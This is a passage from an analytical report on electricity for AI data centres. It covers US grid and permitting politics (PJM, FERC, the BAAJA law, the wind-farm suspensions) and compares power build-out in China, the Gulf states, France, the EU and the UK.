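PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and serves the data centres of northern Virginia, already had a plan that would have let it curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. The White House's energy council and governors in the region had pushed in the same direction, urging PJM to have data centres bring their own generation and to give new power plants more certain revenue, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026). Wright had also told developers that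 if no power was available, "you got to bring the energy with you".

On 9 October FERC rejected most of it, including the rules on bringing new capacity. The commission found that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. A commission whose chairman Trump had appointed thus turned down something close to what his White House had requested. The obstacle was the division of powers between Washington and the states, not hostility to data centres among the commissioners. That division dates from 1935, and a president cannot change it by order.

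PJM made a new proposal in November 2026 and expects to open its first application window in late 2027, two years after Wright's request. Studies, grid upgrades and construction will follow. A company that started building a large data centre when Wright wrote his letter could finish it before PJM accepted an application under the new rules. Utilities can keep connecting data centres under the old arrangements until then, so the delay prolongs uncertainty more than it stops work. PJM has also delayed a purchase of 6.8 GW of backup capacity, about what seven 1 GW data centres draw at full load.

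Supporters of federal control can reasonably argue that this would have gone faster under a single authority. A Senate bill would give FERC jurisdiction over connecting loads of 150 MW or more, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. But without a new law, a federal rule would probably have led the states to sue, and developers would have had to wait for the courts.

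### Who pays, and who can refuse

Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and plants across all their customers, so a family can end up paying for a substation that serves a data centre. The price PJM pays power plants to be available rose about ninefold for the year beginning in June 2025, and expected data-centre demand was a main cause. T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain* reports a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres will account for nearly three quarters of the growth in American electricity demand from 2026 to 2035, and that wholesale prices will rise by 46 percent over the same period.

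Trump responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But the pledge is a promise from companies to the president, so it gives households no right to a refund, and members of both parties wanted a law. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* quotes Representative Evans saying that one House bill "codifies" the pledge. By then even politicians who believed in the race were attaching conditions to the power it needed. Another supporter of the bill, quoted in E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, wanted to win "the race to AI dominance" without making communities pay for it. Google and Microsoft also backed the bill.

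In November 2026, anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had promised to clamp down on them, according to Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, interpreted the result as a vote to slow down. That interpretation may be too simple, because voters had many other reasons to punish the governing party.

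Developers who cannot get power in Virginia have usually turned to Texas, but Texas too has paused data-centre connections. While the pause lasts, it is harder to escape a shortage in one state by moving to another. Local opposition can be just as effective at holding back construction. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a guide for developers, advises that whether a data centre gets built depends first on community support and then on state and local permits. In Nevada, a judge halted a data centre on public land because the administration had tried to fast-track it past the required environmental study, according to NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*. The administration was considering more than 35 others on public land.

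### The permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, or BAAJA, is the most durable of the federal measures, because a later president cannot cancel it by executive order. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it on 3 December. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a fundamental change to federal permitting. An environmental lawyer quoted in WHQR's *Clean energy groups split on potential benefits, harms* (2026) criticized it as the most significant rewrite of environmental law in 50 years.

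BAAJA's main target is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Reviews often take five years or more, according to WHYY's *House passes bill to speed up energy, infrastructure permits*. Congress had already limited short assessments to one year and full studies to two, and BAAJA makes those limits easier to enforce. If an agency is late, the developer can take it to court. Once the study is out, other federal agencies generally have 90 or 120 days to decide on the remaining permits. The reviewing agency also has to compare the project only with alternatives that meet the developer's goals and with the option of building nothing.

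The changes to lawsuits go further. Only people who commented during the review and can point to direct harm may sue under NEPA, and they must go straight to a court of appeals, as Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) explains. Even if they win, the permit stays in force. The table compares some of the old and new limits, drawing on Sheppard, NRDC, Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* and National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*.

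| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over an environmental review | up to 6 years | 150 days |
| If a court finds the review faulty | court can cancel the permit or halt work | work continues while the agency corrects the review, within 180 days |
| State water-quality review of an interstate power line or gas pipeline | up to 1 year | up to 9 months |
| Usual period for consultation on endangered species | 90 days | 60 days |
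| Wetland a data centre may fill under a general permit | half an acre | 2 acres |

Under these rules, the Nevada judge could not have stopped the data centre on NEPA grounds. Courts can still temporarily halt a project for breaking most other federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act, which stopped Tellico Dam in 1978.

BAAJA revises nuclear licensing as well as environmental review. Freedom Bunker's *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a less reliable source than the law firms, reports that the Senate added four of six House nuclear bills to it. One of the six would end the NRC's mandatory hearing when nobody has requested one. Such hearings had delayed three unopposed applications for advanced reactors, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing*. Hurrying the NRC may create new problems. As introduced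 in September, BAAJA required a final decision on the environmental review within 45 days of the finished study, but the NRC's own hearings and appeals can last longer. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* examines this conflict in detail.

Permitting takes up about 40 percent of the roughly ten years needed for a new reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Even if Congress had abolished permitting, a reactor begun in 2027 would not open until about 2033.

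BAAJA also turns part of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. A utility may not pass the extra cost of serving a new data centre on to other customers, and it must get a financial guarantee from the developer before it builds anything. If the data centre closes early, its owner still has to pay. These protections cover new power plants as well as lines. In the September text, they applied to sites or groups of sites that draw at least 20 MW.

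*Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat, described the duty as a choice between paying for the extra demand and building a power source. According to Sheppard, however, it is the states that may require a data centre to procure new generation or limit what it draws from the grid. Congress thus left it to the states to impose the kind of condition that PJM had tried to impose and FERC had rejected in October. A federal rule on what data centres pay for transmission will take longer, and on the September timetable FERC could finish it as late as May 2029.

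The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that the grid charges could cost developers up to $6 billion a year, according to Mint. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The charges may protect households, but they will do little to discourage building.

### What the law leaves in place

Trump's officials predicted that BAAJA could unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for solar is far more modest. About 74 GW of planned solar projects need some federal permit, and the law could bring 22 GW of those online about seven months sooner. At the usual American capacity factor, that would be a one-time gain of about 27 TWh, or 0.6 percent of a year's generation, mostly after 2028. The lasting effect may be larger, because Wood Mackenzie expects total solar capacity to be 11 percent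 higher by 2030 as a result of the law.

Power lines could gain more from the law. FERC can now approve qualifying interstate lines without waiting for the Energy Department to designate a corridor, and utilities can restring existing routes with better cable without a NEPA review. A study cited in Grist's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* found that widespread restringing could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035. NRDC opposed the law but estimated that lines that used to take ten years or more could take half as long. But nobody has settled who pays for a line that crosses several states, a dispute that has long slowed construction.

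The law changes little for projects that need only state or local permits, and Wood Mackenzie says most projects in development fall into this group. WHQR points out that the law will matter less in the Southeast, where state-regulated monopolies build mostly on private land. The law does order a simpler grid connection process, with fixed fees that developers will know in advance, so Wood Mackenzie is too harsh in saying it ignores the queue of power plants waiting to connect. But new rules will not by themselves clear the projects already waiting.

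David Brown of Wood Mackenzie expects the law's effect to depend on whether agencies have the capacity to finish reviews on time. Congress can vote to shorten a review to two years, but agencies still need biologists and engineers to do the work, and a rushed study is more likely to contain errors that opponents can challenge in court.

### The administration against wind and solar

Trump ordered agencies to stop approving wind projects the same day he declared the energy emergency. States led by New York sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge struck down the order as illegal, as Heatmap's *Trump's Executive Order Banning Wind Ruled Illegal* reports. Two weeks later the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms along the East Coast, citing national security. Judges had let all five resume by early February.

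Those five wind farms have a combined capacity of about 5.8 GW. At the average capacity factor for American wind, they would produce 2 GW, about a sixth of the average output of all the plants the country added in 2025. Offshore wind usually has a higher capacity factor than that average. The farms are also in the crowded coastal states, two of them in or near PJM's territory, where new supply is hardest to get. The interruption lasted only weeks, but lenders will take it into account when they consider financing the next wind farm.

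Doug Burgum, who runs the department that suspended the wind farms, had warned that the United States could lose the AI race for lack of power. In July 2025 the department had already begun requiring his office's approval for dozens of routine decisions on wind and solar projects. He would answer that he wants baseload power, and that wind cannot run a data centre on a still night. That is a fair argument for building other plants as well, but it does not explain why the government would stop wind farms that private investors had already paid for and partly built.

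Congress added to the pressure in July 2025 by ending the tax credits for wind and solar early. To qualify, projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. BAAJA did not change those deadlines.

It did, however, bar the government from revoking permits that were in effect on or after 6 November 2026, except in limited circumstances. A developer who proves bad faith can recover up to half of its construction spending. Oil companies wanted this protection too, because they feared that a Democratic president would treat pipelines as Trump had treated wind farms. Another provision lets developers sue for damages of at least 50 percent of expected construction costs if agencies systematically delay permits for one type of energy.

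Lawyers disagree about how strong the protection is. National Law Review calls the exceptions very limited, but Sheppard notes that they include any action an agency takes "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which a determined official could interpret very broadly. Proving discrimination requires evidence of an intentional pattern, and a developer would need much longer to prove a pattern of delay than an agency would need to create one. House Democratic leaders voted against the bill partly because it did not guarantee that the administration would let low-carbon projects proceed, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

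### How much of the build-up comes from rivalry

The United States added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, barely more than the 51 GW it added in 2024, before Trump's measures. Developers had begun nearly all of the 2025 plants before he took office. They planned to add far more in 2026, but the approaching end of the tax credits gave solar developers a reason to hurry that was unrelated to China. The capacity running in December 2026 because of Trump's measures was mainly a few gigawatts of old coal plants that the Energy Department kept open.

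Gas plants are better evidence of a build-up driven by AI. About a third of the gas capacity under construction in August 2026 was to supply data centres directly, and private customers are paying for that third. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the four big technology firms' whole $725 billion would buy 14.5 GW of clusters, though some of the money goes abroad or to other things. Power is a small part of what a data centre costs, so these companies would pay for it even without rivalry with China. Wood Mackenzie estimates that a one-year delay to a 100 MW site could cost its developer billions of dollars in lost revenue.

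These companies are racing mostly against one another. Google, Meta and OpenAI would still compete for customers if China had no AI industry. Defenders of mobilisation could argue, probably with some truth, that the government made the companies' spending safer because of China, by offering land, speeding up permits and refusing to regulate AI. But the government also imposed tariffs on imported equipment and attacked wind power, and nobody has measured the net effect.

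Older energy aims explain much of the rest. Trump promised to revive coal in 2016, long before data centres strained the grid. The energy emergency leaves out wind and solar, so it looks more like a continuation of that programme than a plan to get electricity from any available source. The AI Action Plan and the opening of federal sites to data centres would be the hardest measures to explain without the rivalry, but neither had a large effect on supply by the end of 2026.

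BAAJA is the best test of whether rivalry with China moved Congress, because Congress had tried to pass something similar before. Trump presented it as a way to compete with China when he signed it, although AP noted that he did not mention data centres in his remarks. Yet China was already building far more power plants than the United States when, by Freedom Bunker's count, three earlier attempts failed in four years. By November 2026, electricity prices had risen and Democrats had won the House. Brown believes that voters who felt the cost of delay in their energy bills "ultimately" caused legislators to act. Republican leaders also wanted to finish before Democrats took control in January. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted no despite the race with China because they objected to the power to take private land for transmission lines.

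## China, the Gulf states and Europe: building with and without a race

Concern about electricity bills seems to have influenced the US Congress more than concern about China. China's own motives are just as hard to determine. It adds about ten times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. Chinese plans and forecasts suggest that the country was already building this fast for other reasons and that AI became a reason late, though many Americans take the pace as a sign that China is racing.

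### Does China build power because of AI?

Under its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, China aims to add about 1,500 GW of capacity, two thirds of it renewable. According to Tian and Wen, this is more than the European Union's total capacity. OPIS's *China Maps 2030 Clean Energy Targets, Power Market Reforms* puts China's total at 5,400 GW in 2030, up from 3,890 GW in 2025. The increase averages about 300 GW a year, little more than half of what China added in 2025. This planned slowdown suggests that the government has not decided to win a race by building power plants.

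The target is a poor guide to what China will build, because its planners often choose numbers they can beat. In 2020 Xi Jinping promised 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030, and China reached that total six years early, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* Mint reports a Bloomberg forecast that China will add 3,400 GW in five years, more than twice the official target.

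Chinese officials now give computing as a reason to expand the electricity supply. China's National Energy Administration (NEA) expects electricity consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030. According to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), an NEA official explaining this growth named computing first, before electric vehicles, other industries and households. *新興產業推升需求 陸每年新增三個上海用電量*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, attributes about 100 TWh of the yearly growth, or 17 percent, to computing and 37 percent to the modernisation of traditional industry.

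The NEA's forecast for 2030 implies a larger share for computing. Chinese computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*. The agency expects them to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6 percent of national consumption, as Sun and Yang (2026) reported in *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*. That is an average increase of 126 TWh a year, or 21 percent of the expected growth in national consumption. An older Bloomberg estimate, also in Mint, attributed only 6 percent of Chinese demand growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centres, against 38 percent of American growth. By late 2026 the official figures no longer supported the view, well founded in 2025, that AI hardly mattered to Chinese power planning.

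Some other forecasters expect much less than 800 TWh. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* projects that data centres will reach 2.3 percent of national consumption by the end of the decade, which would be roughly 310 TWh. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of 400 to 600 TWh. Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* is close to the official figure, but TechRadar's *China’s data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea* reports that the consultancy had forecast only 479 TWh a year earlier. Wood Mackenzie's forecast may well change again, given that it rose by 60 percent in a year.

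"Computing" in these statistics also covers far more than AI. am730 reports that China had 42 large AI computing centres in 2025, each with more than 10,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 42 centres with 10,000 chips each would use 5.5 TWh a year, or 3 percent of the 170 TWh. Even if they averaged 50,000 chips, they would use only about a sixth of the total. The rest goes to smaller AI sites and to ordinary servers for shopping, banking and video.

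Without any growth in computing, Chinese electricity consumption would still rise by about 475 TWh a year on the NEA's figures, almost as much as it rose in 2025. The build-up began long before the AI boom. Plants that burn no fossil fuel made up 25 percent of China's capacity in 2010 and 62 percent in May 2026, according to Interfax's *Китай создаст к 2030 году новую систему экологически чистой и низкоуглеродной энергетики*. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 4.9 percent a year, down from an average of 6.5 percent over the past decade.

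China's new energy plans focus more on losing fuel supplies than on any other foreign danger. In 2026 the war in Iran disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Logan's *China Energy Brief* finds that energy security is central to the energy plan Beijing issued that June. China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption* finds the same reasoning in the separate renewables plan, which cites the war. This motive resembles France's after the 1973 oil shock more than that of the Manhattan Project.

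Computing does appear in the June plan. DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026) describes this as the first time Beijing has made AI's power needs part of its national energy strategy. If AI had driven the expansion, it would probably have appeared in a national energy plan before the country had 3,890 GW of generating capacity.

### How the building gets done

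pv magazine's *China’s new five-year plan deepens shift toward focus on renewables system* (2026) explains that five-year plans guide investment approvals, infrastructure planning, the allocation of land and local industrial strategy. A target can therefore have a large effect even if nobody is obliged to meet it. *The 15th Five Year Plan*, an unofficial English translation of the energy plan, lists the 5,400 GW as "anticipatory". The binding targets are for total energy production, the share of energy from non-fossil sources, and carbon emissions per unit of electricity.

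Local governments control the land and many of the permits. A mayor whose solar farm or data centre fits the plan can usually expect approval from above, and neighbours who object have little chance of stopping it in court. Local officials also have a personal reason to build, because their superiors judge them largely on results. Beijing can change which results count, and Logan mentions a recent initiative that adds coal and oil use to these evaluations.

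Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, and they borrow cheaply. State Grid, which covers more than 80 percent of the country, and China Southern Power Grid sold a record 901 billion yuan of bonds at home in 2025, according to Fortune's *China’s power ‘supergrid’ gives Xi buffer against energy shocks* (2026). Their bonds paid an average of 1.7 percent in early 2026. At that rate, interest on a trillion yuan of debt is 17 billion yuan a year, compared with 50 billion at 5 percent. The two companies plan to spend about 5 trillion yuan by 2030. They spent nearly 400 billion in the first half of 2026, as Yicai's *China’s Two Power Grid Giants Ramp Up Fixed Asset Investment* reports, so they will have to spend faster to reach that total.

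Much of this money goes into moving power from the deserts and rivers of the west to the cities of the east. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose little power over long distances. *Çin'in 2030'a kadar yaklaşık 3 trilyon dolarlık enerji yatırımı elektriğe odaklanıyor* (Kabakcı, 2026) reports that the plan includes 15 more, and that capacity to send power from west to east should rise from 340 GW to more than 420 GW. In most of China, a single company plans each line, owns it and borrows the money to build it, which avoids the cost-sharing disputes that slow the construction of American lines.

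Li overstates China's integration by giving the credit to a "nationally unified grid". The energy plan makes a unified national electricity *market* a goal for 2030, so China did not have one in 2026. A line between two provinces is of limited use if the receiving province would rather run its own coal plants.

Provinces compete for data centres much as American states do. In January 2026 the governor of Gansu, a poor province in the northwest, promised to speed up projects in the city of Qingyang and raise its computing power to more than 150,000 petaflops that year. China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects, says provincial legislature* (2026) reports that the city had 100,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and one H100 chip performs about that many in a number format commonly used for training. If Gansu counts in that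 format, Qingyang had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI installed at one site in Memphis in 2024. In August 2026 Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities in Inner Mongolia, signed 13 computing and equipment projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, according to Li.

Coal is the best recent example of a sudden motive speeding up Chinese construction. MERICS's *China's new five-year plan upgrades climate objectives* describes how permits for coal plants soared after power shortages in 2021 and 2022. Many of the plants will open between 2026 and 2030. The blackouts alarmed officials, who already had the builders, lenders and land they needed to build the plants. This fits Gennaioli and Voth's theory, except that the threat was domestic.

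### Moving the computing west

In 2022, 80 percent of China's computing was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. The government's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme tries to bring the two together by moving work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models and storing data, to the west. Services that need an instant response stay near their users. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) traces the programme to a plan of May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released.

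In June 2026 an official at China's National Energy Administration said that the country's western regions would in future send out tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, as well as electricity, coal and gas (Sing Tao Headline, *AI生成5秒视频等同充满10部手机 国家能源局吁节约用电*, 2026). Doug Burgum had told North Dakota's oil industry almost exactly the same thing a month earlier. Both men were promoting remote regions with plenty of energy, from which data is easier to move than coal.

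The economic case for the programme is weaker than its supporters claim. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), justified it by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs. ChinaTalk objects that operating costs are only part of the total. Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips, which cost the same in Gansu as in Shanghai. If electricity is about 5 percent of the cost of buying and powering a chip, as estimated earlier, halving the electricity price would cut that cost by about 2.5 percent. Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, puts the cost of building and running a western data centre at 50 to 70 percent of the eastern cost. That can hardly be right for an AI site unless the figure excludes the chips.

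Companies have begun to move all the same. Electricity use at the programme's hubs has grown by an average of 39.5 percent a year over the last three years, and by 66.5 percent at the one in Inner Mongolia, according to am730. Some of the hubs are outside the west, however, including the one around Beijing, where electricity use has grown by 33.3 percent a year.

Beijing also wants data centres to use renewable power directly. New ones at the national hubs are supposed to get 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. In July 2026 the government for the first time required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). China's first large direct-supply project had started in May at Zhongwei in the northwestern region of Ningxia, with 500 MW of solar and another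 1.5 GW of wind planned, according to a caption in Xie's article. At China's average capacity factor for wind and solar, all 2 GW would deliver about 330 MW on average, enough for one cluster of about 200,000 chips. The cluster would still need batteries or the grid when the wind drops at night.

For now, coal plants supply about 70 percent of the electricity that Chinese data centres use, according to an IEA estimate quoted in Beijing Review. The estimate is more credible because a Chinese magazine included it even though it is one of the less flattering figures in the article.

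### What the speed costs

China has rushed to build wind and solar plants but wastes a lot of their output. When the grid cannot take all of it, operators turn some plants down, which is known as curtailment. The official curtailment rate is just under 10 percent, according to Logan, and the government recently raised its limit from 5 percent to 10. Many analysts think the true rate is substantially higher. At 2025 production levels, curtailing 10 percent of potential wind and solar output would waste about 250 TWh a year, more than all of China's computing used in 2025.

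New lines and batteries would help, but Fortune reports that China underuses the ones it has, and that investors are asking how the grid companies will repay their record debts. So far the companies can afford the debts. State Grid's cash flow covers its interest payments about 14 times, a higher ratio than at many foreign utilities.

Officials defended most of the coal plants approved after the shortages as backup for wind and solar, but MERICS cites research showing that China does not need more coal power for this. The plants could also keep emissions high. Non-fossil sources are due to supply half of China's electricity in 2030, up from 42.3 percent in 2025. But if total consumption reaches the expected 13,500 TWh, fossil-fuel plants would still have to produce roughly 750 TWh more than in 2025, which is more than the 630 TWh that the NEA expects computing to add.

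China has also overbuilt data centres. Developers and local governments scrapped more than 100 projects within 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. The NDRC responded by banning small computing projects funded by local authorities and asking developers for proof of customers. Rystad Energy mentions a national target for data centres to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, which suggests many were using less.

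China has idle data centres despite its shortage of advanced chips. They are often far from customers, and they contain many different kinds of chip that do not work well together. The planned network for selling surplus computing will have to overcome both problems. Competition between provinces explains much of this, because governors get credit for opening data centres but leave others to find the customers.

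Some of the excess could be useful if China obtained millions of good chips, either by making them or because Washington relaxed its export controls. China could plug many of them in at once, while an American company might wait years for a grid connection. China need not have planned this advantage, just as France did not plan its surplus of reactors.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Official Chinese plans mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan set targets of more than 70 percent take-up of smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It set no date for superintelligence. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* distinguishes between a race to develop more powerful models and a race to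 apply AI across the economy, and says China is "particularly focused" on the second. This is an ambitious aim if Jeffrey Ding is right that adoption brings more power than invention.

Chinese officials compete with the United States, but they talk most about independence. In May 2026 vice-premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for self-reliance and better Chinese hardware and software. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) interprets the visit as a push for a self-sufficient national computing network under state leadership. American export controls give the Chinese government enough reason to want such a network, whether or not it believes in superintelligence.

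Some company leaders are much more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented the company's plan for superintelligence and said that its cloud data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is growth of about 26 percent a year, slower than the 36 percent that the NEA's forecast implies for all Chinese computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company aims for AGI and that the shortage of advanced chips holds it back more than money does. Neither man speaks for the state, but Beijing has not stopped either of them and could take over a private project that began to succeed.

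Chinese state media freely use the language of a race. Li describes electricity as an important ticket to "the finals of the AI race" and calls it Washington's weak point. Beijing Review asks whose energy strategy will work better. Both articles are in English, for foreign readers, so they are good evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to think China has the advantage in electricity, but poor evidence of why it builds power plants. American companies also use the claim that China is winning on power, quoting its construction figures to get help from Washington.

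Public evidence supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but it could not reveal a secret project. A site that drew 5 GW all year would use 44 TWh, about 0.4 percent of Chinese consumption, and would not stand out in national statistics. It would also need more than 3 million chips, which would be much harder for China to spare without anyone noticing. Beijing most likely wants to lead in using AI and to stop depending on American chips, while keeping its options open on superintelligence, though American policy could change this position.

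### Money, reactors and queues elsewhere

The Gulf states, France, the EU and the UK all want more AI computing, and none of their governments has published a plan to build superintelligence first. Their motives are similar enough that differences in capacity are easier to see. The table uses government and developer announcements made by the end of 2025, except for the UK's 50 GW, which comes from a later count.

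| | Announced for data centres (GW) | In service, or first stage due |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 at one campus | 0.2 due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 by 2030 | up to 0.2 due in 2026 |
| France | 1.4 at the largest campus | first stage due in 2028 |
| EU "gigafactories" | about 0.75 | none in service in 2025 |
| UK | 50 proposed, 6 in the government's forecast for 2030 | about 2 in service in 2025 |

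Announcements are a poor measure of capacity, as the table's UK row shows. The UK has announced by far the most gigawatts but has some of the longest waits for a grid connection. The Emirates announced a tenth as much but expected to open a first stage within about a year and a half. These cases suggest that money, a strong grid and a lack of veto points matter more than how badly a government wants AI. The evidence is weak, however, because most of these projects had hardly begun and their opening dates were only projections.

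The Emirates had shown before the AI boom that it could build large power plants. Work on the Barakah nuclear plant began in 2012, and its four South Korean reactors, with a combined capacity of about 5.6 GW, were all in service by 2024. They supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The state-owned company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar panels with enough batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027. The country bought much of this ability from abroad, which suggests that a rich state can make up for some of the engineers it lacks, provided nobody at home can block the work.

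In the Gulf, the US government can hold back AI projects by refusing to license chip exports. G42, the Emirati company behind the 5 GW campus, needs American chips, and in November 2025 the US allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced ones. Even if each drew 3 kilowatts, together they would draw about 105 MW, roughly a fiftieth of what the campus is meant to supply. OpenAI and its partners are to use 1 GW of the campus for their Stargate project, so much of the computing would serve American companies.

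Saudi Arabia got permission for the same number of chips. Its state-backed company Humain, founded in May 2025, hopes to expand from 1.9 GW in 2030 to more than 6 GW in 2034. The kingdom mainly wants an industry that will outlast oil, which is a reason to build quickly but not to be first. Both countries must also take into account Iran's March 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf. The IEA expects the conflict could affect where companies build.

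France needs hardly any new power plants for its first large AI sites. It exported a net 89 TWh of electricity in 2024, an average of about 10 GW. In principle, that could run ten 1 GW data centres, though the surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings and other countries now rely on it. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and other AI projects, and told investors "plug, baby, plug". The Emirates promised a large part of the money. EDF has offered developers land beside its plants where grid connections already exist, which could save them years. Macron talks about competing with the United States and China, but France ordered the reactors that make this possible mainly because of an oil shock.

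The EU's plans are small by comparison. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, five gigafactories would draw a total of 0.75 GW, less than one of the largest American sites. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* forecast in April 2025 that Europe's data centres would use only about 45 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, compared with increases of 175 TWh in China and 240 TWh in America.

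Europe mainly lacks grid connections in the places where developers want to build, such as Dublin, Frankfurt and Amsterdam, rather than power plants. EU electricity consumption will stay below its level before the 2022 energy crisis until at least 2028, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Some older plants have closed since then, but the grid as a whole has carried more electricity than it does now. The Commission can offer money for chips, but national regulators and grid companies decide who gets connected.

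British ministers have made AI a priority and have designated "AI growth zones" where data centres are to get planning permission and power sooner. Developers have responded with more proposals than the country could supply. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* counts about 140, which would need 50 GW in total, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Most will never open, since developers often apply in several places and build in one. But each application can take up a place in the queue for a grid connection, and the grid companies have to work out which ones are serious before they can connect any.
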